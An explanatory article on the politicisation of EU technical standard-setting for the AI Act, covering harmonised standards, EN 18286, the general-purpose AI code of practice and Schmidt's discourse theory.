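# Politicisation of technical standard-setting for AI safety requirements

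## How a legal requirement becomes a technical standard

A technical standard is an agreed document that specifies how to design, test or manage a product or process. Private organisations write most standards, and companies follow them by choice. In the European Union, a company can also show that its product complies with the law by following certain standards. The EU's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is meant to work this way. Its most demanding rules short of a ban apply to high-risk AI systems, which are those in certain uses, such as recruitment, credit assessment or border control, or in certain classes of product, such as medical devices and lifts. The provider, meaning the company or body that develops such a system or has it developed, must meet a list of requirements before selling it or putting it to use in the EU.

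The legislature wrote those requirements in general terms. Article 15 requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Under Article 10, providers must examine their data for biases that could harm health, safety or fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination, and must take appropriate measures against them. Neither article specifies an error rate, a test method or a threshold. Someone has to decide how often a system that ranks job applicants may be wrong, and how far its errors may differ between groups of applicants. Employers, applicants, trade unions and software companies have reasons to disagree about this. If a parliament made the decision, their disagreement would appear in amendments, speeches and votes. In the EU, expert committees in private standards organisations make much of the decision, and it is less clear where anyone could object or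 what an objection could change.

Political scientists call an issue politicised when it becomes publicly visible, opposing sides contest it, and a growing range of actors takes an interest in it. Drafting a standard in committee may remove this kind of conflict, hide it or move it elsewhere. The outcome depends first on who takes part at each stage and what they can still change.

### Essential requirements and the New Approach

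The method dates from 1985. Before then, the European Community tried to write technical detail into its directives, and negotiations over a single class of product could take years. Under the "New Approach", legislation contains only essential requirements and European standards supply the technical detail, as the European Commission explained in a 2026 reply to the European Ombudsman, which investigates complaints against EU institutions. An essential requirement states the result a product must achieve or the hazard its maker must deal with, and leaves the technical solution open. For example, EU toy law bans small parts that could choke a young child, and the matching standard gives the dimensions of a test cylinder that a part must not fit into.

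Regulation (EU) No 1025/2012 now governs the relationship between the two kinds of text. It recognises three European standards organisations. The two that matter here, CEN and CENELEC, are private bodies whose members are the national standards bodies of 34 countries. Under Article 10, the Commission can send them a standardisation request, which asks for standards to support a particular law. A European standard that they adopt in response is a harmonised standard. If the Commission finds the standard satisfactory, it publishes the reference in the EU's Official Journal. This step, called citation, triggers the presumption of conformity, which means that authorities must treat anyone who follows the standard as meeting the legal requirements it covers, until someone shows otherwise.

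In its public questions and answers on AI standards, the European Commission describes the presumption as a shift in the burden of proof. A public authority has to demonstrate that a system does not comply, whereas the provider would otherwise have to demonstrate that it does. A finished standard does not have this effect until the Commission cites it.

### Articles 40, 41 and 43 of the AI Act

Three articles link this process to high-risk AI. Under Article 40, a system that complies with cited harmonised standards, or parts of them, is presumed to conform to the legal requirements, but only as far as those standards or parts cover them.

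Under the 2024 text of Article 41, the Commission may adopt its own technical rules, called common specifications, as a fallback if the standards organisations refuse a request, miss its deadline, or deliver standards that do not meet the request or pay too little attention to fundamental rights. It may do so only if no reference to suitable harmonised standards has appeared in the Official Journal or is likely to appear within a reasonable period. Common specifications carry the same presumption of conformity as harmonised standards, but a provider that departs from them, unlike one that departs from a standard, must justify its own solution as at least equivalent. The Commission told the Ombudsman that it was not planning any common specifications but would reconsider if the finished standards failed its assessment.

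Article 43 sets out who checks the system. For most of the high-risk uses listed in the Act, the provider assesses itself through a procedure called internal control, whether or not it has used harmonised standards. In the 2024 text, providers of biometric systems may choose internal control only if they have applied harmonised standards or common specifications in full. Otherwise a notified body, an independent assessor designated by a member state, must examine the provider's quality management and technical documentation. AI systems in products already covered by EU safety law, such as machinery or toys, go through the procedure set by that law. Some of these laws let a manufacturer skip outside assessment if it follows harmonised standards, but with AI systems it must also apply standards that cover the AI Act's requirements. In draft guidelines of May 2026, the Commission rejected the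 view that using this option takes a system out of the high-risk class, according to Mondaq's *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines On Classification Of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026).

The Commission's request to CEN and CENELEC covers ten subject areas. Five of them each follow a single article of the Act: risk management (Article 9), the governance and quality of datasets (Article 10), record-keeping through logs (Article 12), transparency and information for users (Article 13) and human oversight (Article 14). Another three, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, all come from Article 15. The last two are quality management systems for providers, including monitoring after a system reaches the market (Article 17), and conformity assessment (Article 43). The standards do not match these areas one to one. According to the Council of the European Union's *Standards in support of AI Act* (2025),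 a presentation to national officials, the drafters planned five foundational standards and several narrower ones on subjects including datasets, bias and computer vision.

### Why a voluntary standard carries weight

No provider has to use any of these documents. The October 2025 draft of the quality management standard, which iTeh Standards' *Artificial intelligence* (2026) reproduces in part, lists four ways to demonstrate compliance: cited harmonised standards, common specifications, other standards, and other technical specifications or solutions. Its example of the last is a company that makes AI-enabled fall detectors and relies on a method it developed itself after an in-depth risk assessment. The draft also states that essential requirements are written so that assessors can apply them even where no harmonised standard exists.

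In practice the four routes are far from equal. The fall-detector company has to work out for itself what "appropriate" robustness means for its device and bears the risk that an authority will disagree, while a competitor that follows a cited standard passes that risk to the authority. For a provider of biometric systems, the choice of route also determines whether an outside assessor is involved. Companies are also unlikely to have a rival national standard to fall back on. *Standard Setting*, by the policy analyst Pouget, points out that national bodies must adopt each harmonised standard as their own and eliminate any national standard that conflicts with it. The EU's Court of Justice has treated cited standards as part of EU law.

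The best evidence of how much these voluntary standards matter is the legislature's decision in July 2026 to postpone the high-risk rules, to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The recitals to the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, give the late standards as one cause of a heavier compliance burden than the legislators had expected. A delay in voluntary standards would have been a weak reason to postpone binding law if most companies could easily have complied without them.

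An authority can still rebut the presumption, and the committee's reading of "appropriate" never formally replaces the words of the Act. But anyone who contests that reading must do so one system at a time and carry the burden of proof. It is therefore easier to object to a requirement while the standard is being drafted.

### From request to citation

The Commission prepares a standardisation request in consultation with the standards organisations and other interested parties. According to Pouget's chronology, it circulated a first draft of the AI request in May 2022, received amendments and queries at the end of June, published a revised draft that December and adopted the request on 22 May 2023. The AI Act became law only in the summer of 2024, so the experts began work on requirements that the legislature was still negotiating. The first request set a deadline of April 2025. In 2025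 the Commission replaced it with a second request, written to fit the final text of the Act, and moved the deadline to August 2026, when most high-risk rules were then due to apply.

CEN and CENELEC set up a joint technical committee for AI, JTC 21, in June 2021. Danish Standards, the Danish national body, runs its secretariat. Experts join through their national bodies, and working groups write the drafts. A working group need not include an expert from every country. It decides by consensus, which in standards work requires the absence of sustained opposition on substantial points but not unanimity. An expert who objects persistently can therefore slow or change a text more easily than a single member of a parliament could. People outside will know little about this, because the internal rules of CEN and CENELEC restrict working documents to the participating bodies. Commission officials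 attend as observers and advise on the law, but do not write the text.

When a draft is mature, the national bodies open it to comment in a public enquiry. The European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) notes that anyone in a member country may respond, even without belonging to the national body. Each national body collects the comments and forms a national position, rather than passing them straight to the drafters. In the 2025 presentation to the Council of the European Union, the speakers asked national bodies to make sure that comments "reflect national consensus". An objection from a trade union or company in the minority at home may therefore go no further. Organisations with partner or liaison status in JTC 21, however, can also comment at European level.

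After the working group deals with the comments from the enquiry, the national bodies hold a formal vote on the finished text. Only small changes are possible after this vote. In October 2025 the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC allowed the AI standards to skip the formal vote if the enquiry vote was positive. In that case, the drafters would take up the enquiry comments in the next version of the standard, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025).

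The European Commission compares the text of the standard with the Act and with its own request. It uses a checklist agreed with CEN and CENELEC, under which a standard should be clear enough to leave no room for arbitrary choices, contain reproducible tests and avoid interpreting the law. The last criterion is hard to reconcile with the committee's task, because turning a word like "appropriate" into a test procedure requires interpreting it. The Commission maintains that it has no power to interfere with the technical content as long as the standard fits the legislation. It can endorse the standard or withhold its endorsement.

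**Citation and formal objection.** If the assessment is favourable, the Commission adopts an implementing decision and publishes the standard's reference in the Official Journal. An annex to the standard shows which clause corresponds to which legal requirement. Under Article 11 of Regulation 1025/2012, a member state or the European Parliament can then object that the standard does not entirely satisfy the requirements it is meant to cover, and the Commission decides whether to keep, restrict or withdraw the reference. Companies, trade unions and consumer groups cannot object themselves. They would have to persuade a government or the Parliament to do so, and companies might already be using the standard by then.

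### The ordinary legislative procedure

The AI Act and the Digital Omnibus both went through the ordinary legislative procedure. Under this procedure, the Commission proposes a law, and the European Parliament and the Council, where national ministers sit, must approve the same text.

| | Harmonised standard | EU regulation |
|---|---|---|
| Who drafts | Experts in a JTC 21 working group, at the Commission's request | The Commission proposes; Parliament and Council revise |
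| Who votes | National standards bodies | Members of the European Parliament, and ministers in the Council |
| What is published | The draft at public enquiry, the finished standard (usually for sale) and its reference in the Official Journal | The proposal, the positions of both institutions, voting results and the full text, free of charge |
| Who can amend | The working group, in response to comments | Parliament and Council, until both approve the same text |

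Legislators also bargain in private, so the table should not be read as a contrast between secrecy and openness. Before the Parliament's vote on the Omnibus in June 2026, its negotiators had held "a number of informal contacts" with the Council and the Commission to settle the text in advance, according to the Council of the European Union's *Outcome of the European Parliament’s first reading* (2026). Standards bodies give anyone in a member country weeks to comment on a complete draft.

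The difference in accountability after the bargaining matters more for politicisation. When ministers adopted the Omnibus on 29 June 2026, the Council published the result in *Voting result* (Council of the European Union, 2026), which directed readers to any statements or explanations of vote on its website. A voter who disliked the outcome could find out how their government had acted. A national standards body is not elected, and its position in a ballot may already be a compromise among the companies, researchers and associations on its national committee. Elected politicians also cannot propose different wording for a standard at any stage, although the Parliament and the member states can object to the text once the Commission has cited it.

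### The path of EN 18286

EN 18286, on quality management systems, was the first AI Act standard to complete the whole process. Article 17 of the Act requires every provider of a high-risk AI system to have a quality management system, with documented procedures for design, testing, data management, monitoring after sale, reporting serious incidents and assigning responsibility among staff.

European standards bodies normally prefer to adopt international standards where they can, and one on a similar subject, ISO/IEC 42001, already existed. The European Commission ruled out adopting it because it found "foundational differences" between the two texts in the meaning of risk and the purpose of the management system. JTC 21 therefore wrote its own document. Smith, in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*, dates the project's approval to October 2024. In the draft, "quality" means fulfilment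 of regulatory requirements, including the protection of health, safety and fundamental rights. The drafters noted that this differs from the general quality standard ISO 9001, in which quality includes customers' expectations. Smith remarks that the definition surprises many people unfamiliar with regulatory quality management.

The public enquiry ran for twelve weeks, from 30 October 2025 to 22 January 2026. National bodies voted and commented. Seventeen organisations with partner or liaison status in JTC 21, including the European Trade Union Confederation and the consumer organisation ANEC, could also comment. National timetables did not always match the European one. The German standards body, DIN (2026), published the draft in German and English on 20 February 2026, priced from €149.80, and took comments on it until 20 April.

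JTC 21 was permitted to skip the formal vote but held one, which closed on 11 June 2026 according to the catalogue entry at iTeh Standards. The national bodies approved the text, as the committee's secretariat confirmed in Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* (2026). The wording of the scope had changed slightly since the October draft, which covered the "definition, implementation, maintenance and improvement" of a quality management system. The later catalogue description omits "improvement" and adds that the standard is primarily for organisations that place high-risk systems on the market or put them into service. Changes of this size are typical between enquiry and vote, and few people outside the process would notice them.

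CEN and CENELEC adopted EN 18286:2026 on 12 July 2026, according to the regulatory tracker Digital Policy Alert, and the text was on sale before the end of the month. The Commission took about three more months to assess it. Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274 appeared in the Official Journal on 14 October 2026, and the citation took effect the same day. This was just under a year after the enquiry opened and nearly three years and five months after the original request. Adoption came more than a year after the first deadline of April 2025 and a few weeks before the second, in August 2026.

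The legal effect of EN 18286 is narrower than CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) suggested when it announced the standard's publication and declared that it "changes everything". According to the law firm Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026), the presumption covers Article 17, which concerns the provider's organisation. A company that fully follows the standard is presumed to have proper procedures for testing its recruitment software, but not to have made the software accurate enough under Article 15 or to have dealt adequately with bias in the data under Article 10.

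In the recitals to its 2025 request, the European Commission described the presumption under Article 40 as one of conformity with Articles 9 to 15. That range omits Article 17, which covers quality management, although the request asked for a standard on that subject.

The standards that people outside the industry have most reason to disagree about were much further behind. When EN 18286 was ready for publication in July 2026, the drafts on risk management and cybersecurity were still out for public enquiry, and the enquiries on bias and on data quality had not begun. Danish Standards expected those two to open in September.

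## Coordinative and communicative discourse

The political scientist Vivien Schmidt distinguishes coordinative discourse, in which people making policy talk mostly to one another (as experts do when drafting a standard on bias), from communicative discourse, in which politicians address the public (as a minister does when defending the AI Act in a television interview). Her theory suggests how a committee could settle a disputed question with little public argument.

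### Schmidt's theory of ideas and discourse

In *Discursive Institutionalism*, Schmidt (2008) presented her approach as the newest of four "new institutionalisms", theories of how rules, routines and norms shape politics. The older three explain political behaviour by people's fixed interests, the lasting effects of early decisions, or cultural norms. Schmidt argues that all three explain stability better than change. People also change institutions by thinking of alternatives and persuading others to accept them, so she studies what they say, to whom and where.

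Schmidt sorts the ideas conveyed in this discourse into two types. Cognitive ideas concern what is the case and what would work, while normative ideas concern what is good or right. For example, it is a cognitive claim that a certain test reveals whether recruitment software makes more errors with women than with men, and a normative claim that women should not bear a higher risk of wrongful rejection. A clause in a standard that caps the difference in error rates depends on both types, because someone has to know how to measure the difference and judge how much is tolerable.

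"Discourse" covers both ideas and the exchange in which people express them. Coordinative discourse takes place among the people who make a policy as they try to reach agreement. Schmidt includes civil servants, elected officials, experts, organised interests and activists in this group. Communicative discourse takes place between political actors and the public. Leaders, spokespeople and party activists present and defend a policy, and opposition parties, journalists, social movements and voters respond.

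Coordinative and communicative discourse are usually connected. Policymakers work out an idea, politicians take it to the public, and the reaction may lead to changes. But Schmidt describes cases in which the debate stays among policymakers. Sometimes this is because they expect the public to reject the policy, as with some of the more progressive immigration reforms. In other cases, such as banking reform, the issue is too technical to hold the public's interest. The second explanation matters most for standards.

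The balance between the two kinds of discourse depends on a country's institutions. In what Schmidt calls a simple polity, such as Britain or France, power runs mainly through a single authority. The government can impose a policy without much consultation, but it then has to justify the policy to voters or risk protest and defeat. Communicative discourse is therefore elaborate, while coordinative discourse is thin. In a compound polity, such as Germany or Italy, many authorities and interest groups must agree first, so coordinative discourse is the more elaborate of the two. Leaders there tend to describe the result to the public in vague terms, because a detailed account could upset compromises made in private.

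Schmidt puts the European Union at the far end of this scale, with the weakest communicative discourse of all and the strongest coordinative discourse. It has no elected central government to speak for it and depends on national leaders to explain its policies, while its procedures require agreement among very many participants. If she is right, quiet settlement is normal in EU policy, and a standards committee is only an extreme example.

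Schmidt's best evidence that discourse affects outcomes comes from two countries with similar market reforms. Margaret Thatcher spent years trying to persuade the British public of her reforms, while New Zealand's finance minister, Roger Douglas, assumed that people would accept the reforms once they were in place. Schmidt attributes the more lasting public acceptance in Britain largely to this difference. But in *The Role of Public Discourse in European Social Democratic Reform Projects* (2005), she cautioned that discourse can never count as the independent variable in an explanation of change, because it is so hard to separate from interests, institutions and culture. The same caution applies to standards. A committee's work may attract little attention because of how its members talk, or simply because few people have heard of it.

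### Audience, access and expertise

Schmidt distinguishes coordinative from communicative discourse by its audience and purpose, not by public access, so coordinative discourse need not be closed. Her 2005 paper describes a transparent form, with open meetings covered in the news, and says that the Netherlands long came close to this, while Austria's coordinative discourse was confidential and opaque. Policymakers in both countries were negotiating with each other, but Dutch citizens had a better chance of following the negotiations.

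Schmidt lists experts, activists and organised interests as participants in both coordinative and communicative discourse, so the distinction does not separate experts from lay people. An engineer who proposes a robustness test to a JTC 21 working group is taking part in coordinative discourse. If she then tells a newspaper that the committee has chosen a weak test, she is taking part in communicative discourse, though she draws on the same knowledge and may use the same words.

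Opening a committee's meetings would give more people access to coordinative discourse, and adding human rights lawyers would change which experts take part, but neither reform would by itself make anyone explain a standard to the public. Schmidt argues, however, that a compound polity can do without much communicative discourse if its coordinative discourse includes most of the affected groups, is transparent, and responds to criticism. She also allows that less public debate is occasionally better, as with immigration policies that populists would exploit.

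### How a committee could keep conflict quiet

Schmidt did not write about AI standards, but her theory supports an argument that runs as follows:

1. Drafting a harmonised standard is coordinative discourse.
2. In coordinative discourse, technical and scientific reasons count for more than appeals to values.
3. A participant who objects on grounds of values must therefore restate the objection as a technical comment or drop it.
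4. The public notices a dispute mainly when someone argues about values in front of it.
5. So the public sees little of the conflict over a standard, even if the participants disagree strongly.

The first premise is true almost by definition. Members of JTC 21 negotiate a text with each other, which is what Schmidt means by coordinative discourse. That text is policy in any ordinary sense, because it shifts the burden of proof once the Commission cites it.

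The second premise needs evidence. Schmidt asserts it in the 2005 paper as a tendency: policy actors debate the technical merits of a measure, such as the best way to privatise a company, and often take for granted that it fits society's values. Her cases are mostly national welfare and economic reforms, so the premise may not apply to AI standard-setting. Reasons other than technical merit also count in JTC 21, which interviewees in Gornet and Herman's *A peek into European standards making for AI* (2024) described as a "highly diplomatic arena" with geopolitical and economic stakes.

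The argument depends most on its third premise, which is also the easiest to doubt. The usual comment form in standards work gives it some support, since it has fields for the clause concerned, the type of comment (general, technical or editorial) and a proposed change of wording. Suppose a trade union thinks no employer should use software to infer applicants' emotions. It can write this under "general", but the drafters of a standard on accuracy have no clause in which to put it. If the union instead proposes reporting error rates separately for applicants with disabilities, the drafters can use the comment, but the union is then making a smaller objection.

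*Inclusive AI governance* (Galvagna, 2023), a discussion paper for the Ada Lovelace Institute, offers some support. It suggests that JTC 21 avoids questions about fundamental rights or answers them inadequately, and that its standards deal more with procedure and documentation than with substance. Galvagna acknowledges that she interviewed few people, and she wrote more than a year before the AI Act became law.

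More recent evidence fits the argument's conclusion, that the public sees little of the conflict, but not its explanation. *European standardization in flux* (Hennessy and Mügge, 2026) reports that the Commission actively took part in working-group discussions on AI, especially on difficult questions of fundamental rights, and admits that this was exceptional. Committee members must have been discussing those questions as questions about rights, at least some of the time. Most of the policymakers and lobbyists whom Hennessy and Mügge approached would speak freely only off the record, because the subject was so politically sensitive. The participants knew that they were arguing about politics, and they kept the conflict quiet by not speaking openly to outsiders.

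Schmidt's own account also limits the third premise. She writes that normative arguments become explicit when policy actors disagree on fundamentals, such as whether to privatise at all. This is also when a debate tends to spread into public politics. A committee can therefore, at most, mute disputes among people who already accept the basic policy. A dispute over how to measure bias in recruitment software may stay within the committee, but one over whether employers should use such software at all probably will not.

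The fourth premise is partly a definition, since Schmidt treats values as the main subject of communicative discourse. The factual part is doubtful, because people also notice disputes about money, jobs and foreign influence, and outsiders can supply the language of values when insiders do not. Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group that monitors corporate lobbying, did so in *Bias baked in* (2025). It interviewed more than ten people active in AI standard-setting and told the public that the technology industry presents a highly political activity as purely technical. If the group is right, companies use technical language partly as a strategy and would use it in a parliament too.

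Hennessy and Mügge, citing earlier work by the political scientist Walter Mattli, write that policymakers may like standards bodies to resolve sensitive issues in technical terms, away from public questioning. If so, avoiding public questioning is a reason governments delegate to these bodies as well as a result of delegation.

The argument therefore combines two possible causes, closed meetings and technical language. Both are present in a JTC 21 working group, so studying the committee alone cannot show which has the greater effect. Three other settings combine them differently.

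### Trilogues: political but closed

A trilogue is a closed meeting where representatives of the European Parliament, the Council and the Commission negotiate the final wording of a law. They work from a four-column table showing the Commission's proposal, the Parliament's position, the Council's position and the emerging compromise. In 2018 the EU's General Court ruled that the Parliament could not have a general rule of withholding these tables, but they usually reach the public late or through leaks.

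Under Schmidt's definitions, the trilogues on the AI Act were coordinative discourse, even though elected politicians conducted them. Holding them behind closed doors was not enough to mute conflict, and they were among the most widely reported parts of the process. In November 2023, France, Germany and Italy circulated a paper against binding rules for the large models behind chatbots, and newspapers obtained it within days. The final round that December lasted three days and ended in a late-night press conference. Police use of facial recognition was one of the main points in dispute.

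The Parliament and the Council negotiated behind closed doors, but both had published their positions beforehand, so anyone could compare the compromise with what each side had asked for. The negotiators also had to answer to voters, parties and governments, and several had an interest in telling journalists who was blocking what. Outsiders therefore knew that there was a conflict and what it was about, although they could not see the bargaining itself or most of the intermediate wording.

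### The public enquiry: open but technical

During the public enquiry on a draft standard, outsiders can comment on a complete text, which is more than trilogues allow. The exchange is still coordinative, because nobody has to defend the draft or answer critics in public.

The enquiry on EN 18286, the quality management standard, caused no public dispute comparable to the one over facial recognition. This is weak evidence that technical language reduces conflict more effectively than private negotiation does, because quality management is one of the least contentious subjects in the AI Act. The enquiries on bias and data quality would be a better test.

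The enquiry is also less open than it looks. Readers may have to pay for the draft, and because the working documents are confidential, a newspaper could not easily report that a trade union and a software company had asked for opposite changes to the same clause. When a new version appears, an outsider would struggle to tell whose request had been accepted.

### The code of practice for general-purpose AI models

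The AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose AI models, which can perform a wide range of tasks and underlie products such as ChatGPT. Providers of the most capable ones, which the Act calls models with systemic risk, must evaluate them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. As with high-risk systems, the legislature left the detail for later, this time to a code of practice drawn up under the Commission's AI Office. *Bathtubs, Boundaries, and Sandboxes* (2026) puts the AI Office, when it develops such codes, in the same category as CEN and CENELEC, because all three turn abstract legal commands into specifications that companies can use to demonstrate compliance.

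The AI Office opened the drafting process on 30 September 2024 with an online meeting of nearly 1,000 participants from companies, universities, civil society and elsewhere. They joined four working groups, on transparency and copyright, risk assessment, technical measures against risk, and governance inside companies. Independent experts chaired the groups and wrote the text. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, for example, was a chair of the group on technical measures. Participants commented in meetings and in writing. Model providers also had separate workshops with the chairs, which campaign groups criticised as privileged access.

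The Commission published the first draft of the code on 14 November 2024, the second on 19 December and the third on 11 March 2025. Anyone could read them free of charge. The Act had set a deadline of 2 May 2025, but the final version came out on 10 July.

**Changes to the safety and security requirements.** The most contested change concerned which risks a provider had to examine. The first draft listed six:

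- cyberattacks
- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons
- loss of human control over a model
- the use of models to automate AI research
- large-scale persuasion and manipulation
- large-scale discrimination

In the third draft, the list of risks that every provider of a model with systemic risk had to assess was down to four: cyberattacks, weapons, loss of control and harmful manipulation. Discrimination and other threats to fundamental rights had moved to a second list, which providers only had to consider for inclusion.

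The final version kept the four systemic risks and did not restore discrimination to the list that applies to all providers. The chairs partly accommodated their critics by also requiring providers to follow a process for identifying further systemic risks, including risks to fundamental rights and to society as a whole. On another disputed point, the final text requires testing by outside evaluators as well as by the provider's own staff. A provider does not need outside evaluators if its model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if it searched properly and found no one qualified.

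Technology companies attacked the drafts for going too far. In February 2025 Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, said in Brussels that the company would not sign the code as it stood because some requirements were unworkable. Google's Kent Walker criticised the draft in the press the same month, including its provisions on testing by outsiders. The US mission to the EU sent the Commission objections in April. In early July more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and the French AI developer Mistral, called in an open letter for a two-year pause in parts of the AI Act.

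Others thought the drafts did not go far enough. After the third draft, members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the Act wrote to the responsible Commissioner, Henna Virkkunen. They argued that making it voluntary to address some risks would narrow a law the legislature had already adopted, and that doing so through a code was undemocratic. Publishers, authors and other rights holders campaigned separately against the copyright provisions.

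By early August 2025, about two dozen companies had signed the code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign, and Kaplan argued in a public post that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, approved the code as an adequate way to demonstrate compliance.

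As of late 2026, the code is still voluntary. Under Articles 53 and 55 of the Act, providers may rely on it to demonstrate compliance until a harmonised standard exists, but only a cited standard would give them the stronger protection of a presumption of conformity. A provider that has not signed the code must show the Commission that it complies by other adequate means. The decision whether to sign has mattered more since 2 August 2026, when the Commission's power to fine providers of general-purpose models took effect. JTC 21 is unlikely to produce a replacement soon, because all ten subjects in the Commission's standardisation request concern high-risk systems.

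### Why the code was louder than a standard

Experts wrote the code, and it was about as technical as a draft standard, but members of Parliament, a foreign government and the heads of large companies still argued about it in public. Technical language is evidently not enough to keep a conflict out of public view, and it was already clear from the trilogues that negotiating in private is not enough either.

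| | Who was in the room | What outsiders could read | Language | Public conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act trilogues | Politicians and officials | Both sides' opening positions; leaks | Legal and political | High |
| Enquiry on EN 18286 | Not a meeting; anyone could comment | One draft, for sale | Technical | Low |
| Code of practice | Nearly 1,000 participants, with expert chairs | Three drafts and the final text, free | Technical | High |

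In both of the loud cases, outsiders could compare texts. A reader with no knowledge of model evaluation could compare the first and third drafts of the code and see that discrimination had been removed from the compulsory list. People outside the trilogues could likewise compare the published positions with the deal. In the enquiry on EN 18286, outsiders had only one text and no easy way to see what the drafters had given up to reach it.

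Closure seems to explain more than technical language does, provided that closure means keeping drafts and comments confidential. Keeping people out of the meeting matters less. Technical language probably still has an effect, because it makes changes harder to understand. A cut from six named risks to four is easier to report than a new definition of an error rate, even if the new definition affects more people.

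Three cases are too few to settle the matter, and the code was also unusual because companies had to decide publicly whether to sign. This gave them a reason to threaten refusal in front of journalists. A company that dislikes a draft standard makes no such public decision, and can usually achieve more by sending an engineer to the working group. The code also dealt with a handful of famous companies, and a dispute between Meta and the Commission was likely to receive more attention than one between makers of AI-enabled fall detectors.

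### Criticisms of Schmidt's scheme

The code is hard to place in Schmidt's scheme. The working groups were coordinative, but some participants used each draft to campaign publicly. Her 2005 paper describes a similar mix in France, where governments have handed controversial questions, such as whether pupils may wear headscarves in school, to "committees of sages", who consult widely under heavy media attention and then make a recommendation. Schmidt calls this a semi-coordinative discourse within the communicative sphere. The description fits the code quite well, though it also shows how easily the two forms overlap.

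Ganter and Löblich (2021), in *Discursive Media Institutionalism*, regard the separation as artificial. They point out that all discourse is communicative and that talk behind closed doors is as political as talk in public. They propose to distinguish public, semi-public and non-public spaces instead, and to study how these overlap. Their version describes the code more easily, since the workshops for model providers were non-public, the working groups semi-public, and the published drafts and open letters public. Schmidt would presumably reply that she never claimed the forms were sealed off from each other. According to the 2005 paper, the two spheres overlap in people and mostly in ideas, and the media or dissatisfied insiders can open up a closed debate. Her distinction also captures whether anyone is trying to persuade the public, which a classification by access misses. Nobody had to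 do so in the enquiry on EN 18286, although it was at least semi-public.

The same critics find Schmidt's account of the media thin. She writes as if politicians inform the public and the public responds, but media companies have interests in the policies they report on. News publishers, for example, stood to gain or lose from the code's copyright chapter, so the amount of press coverage is an imperfect measure of how much the public cared. This is a problem for anyone who measures politicisation by counting articles. Ganter and Löblich also call the theory strictly elite-oriented, which is too strong, since Schmidt's 2008 article discusses protest, grass-roots organising and bottom-up influence. But most of her detailed examples are about prime ministers and finance ministers.

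The most serious disagreement is about power. *Taking discourse seriously*, a comparison of Schmidt's work with post-structuralist theory, concludes that her concept of discourse leaves out how power, politics and discourse are related. If the theory treats discourse mainly as an exchange of reasons, it does little to explain who may speak, or why the terms of the discussion keep some objections from occurring to anyone.

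Schmidt has since answered by distinguishing three kinds of power, which Ganter and Löblich summarise. Power through ideas is persuasion. In a working group on bias, for example, a statistician might persuade the others to adopt her test. Power over ideas is control over which ideas circulate, for instance through the choice of experts. The convenor might exercise it by ruling a trade union's comment out of scope. Power in ideas is the authority of assumptions that people no longer notice. Everyone in the group might treat bias as a property of data that a provider can measure and correct, so that nobody asks whether an employer should automate the decision at all.

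This reply has not satisfied the critics. Ganter and Löblich say it still treats ideas as too static and neglects the struggle over them, in which money, position and access determine who is heard. *Advancing Post-Structural Institutionalism*, written after Schmidt responded to an earlier critique by its author, agrees with her on much but still sees a need for a framework built on the power in ideas.

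The argument that standards committees mute conflict depends on why objections disappear. A committee has resolved a conflict if a better argument persuaded a union to drop its objection, but the conflict remains if the convenor ruled the objection out of scope. In an interview for Boston University's *Vivien Schmidt on Understanding Power Through Ideas and Discourse* (2026), Schmidt said that discourse can also exclude, and gave the example of economic experts set on austerity who do not listen to alternatives. To find out whether JTC 21 resolves objections or excludes them, someone would have to compare the comments the drafters received with the text they produced, but CEN and CENELEC do not make those comments public.

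## What politicisation means and how it is measured

Political scientists use "politicisation" for conflict that reaches the public, so people can disagree strongly about a draft standard without politicising it. Much of the research concerns the European Union, where voters were long thought to leave integration to officials. The definitions from this research help to decide what would count as politicisation of AI standards, but the measures were not designed for committees, and a bitter committee dispute can score close to zero on the best-known index.

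### Salience, polarisation and actor expansion

In a 2011 review of the early research, the political scientist Pieter de Wilde defined politicisation as a process in which opinions, interests or values move further apart and people increasingly press them in public on EU policymakers. He found that other researchers thought politicisation sorts people into opposing coalitions, raises doubts about an institution's right to decide, and can change the course of European integration. In AI standard-setting, these effects might be an alliance of trade unions and consumer groups, a public argument over whether a private committee should define acceptable bias, and a change in the law.

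According to Hanspeter Kriesi, who studies European party politics, researchers now largely agree that politicisation has three components: salience (how visible the issue is in public debate), polarisation (how far apart the positions are and how strongly people hold them) and actor expansion (how far the debate spreads beyond those who usually deal with the issue). Only an issue with all three is fully politicised. Some researchers also count the spread of audiences, so a citizen who follows a dispute without speaking contributes to its politicisation. Kriesi adds that the politicisation of European integration has occurred at scattered moments rather than rising steadily. A standard could likewise cause an argument for a few weeks during its public enquiry and then lose public attention.

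### Why authority attracts contest

*Politicization compared* (Michael Zürn, 2019) defines politicisation more broadly, as moving something into the realm of public choice, where people can make a binding collective decision about it. An official who presents a test method as the only scientific option keeps it out of that realm, while a critic politicises it by pointing to an alternative whose errors would affect different people.

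Zürn attributes politicisation beyond the nation state to authority. When an institution starts to make binding decisions, the people bound by them want it to justify those decisions, and a technical justification may not satisfy everyone. Authority also attracts lobbyists. A lobbyist with a limited budget will go to the World Trade Organization if it matters more than national tariff policy. *The politicization of world politics and its effects* (Zürn, 2012) therefore counts both resistance to an institution and greater use of it as politicisation. A trade union that publicly demands a seat in JTC 21 is trying to use the committee, while one that asks Parliament to take the subject away from the committee is resisting it.

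*International authority and its politicization* (Zürn, Binder and Ecker-Ehrhardt, 2012) distinguishes authority to define rules from authority to monitor, interpret and enforce them, and argues that institutions with a high level of authority meet the strongest opposition. JTC 21 defines rules and, in practice, interprets the AI Act, but it does not monitor or punish anyone. If this account is right, its standards should attract more opposition once citation gives them legal effect.

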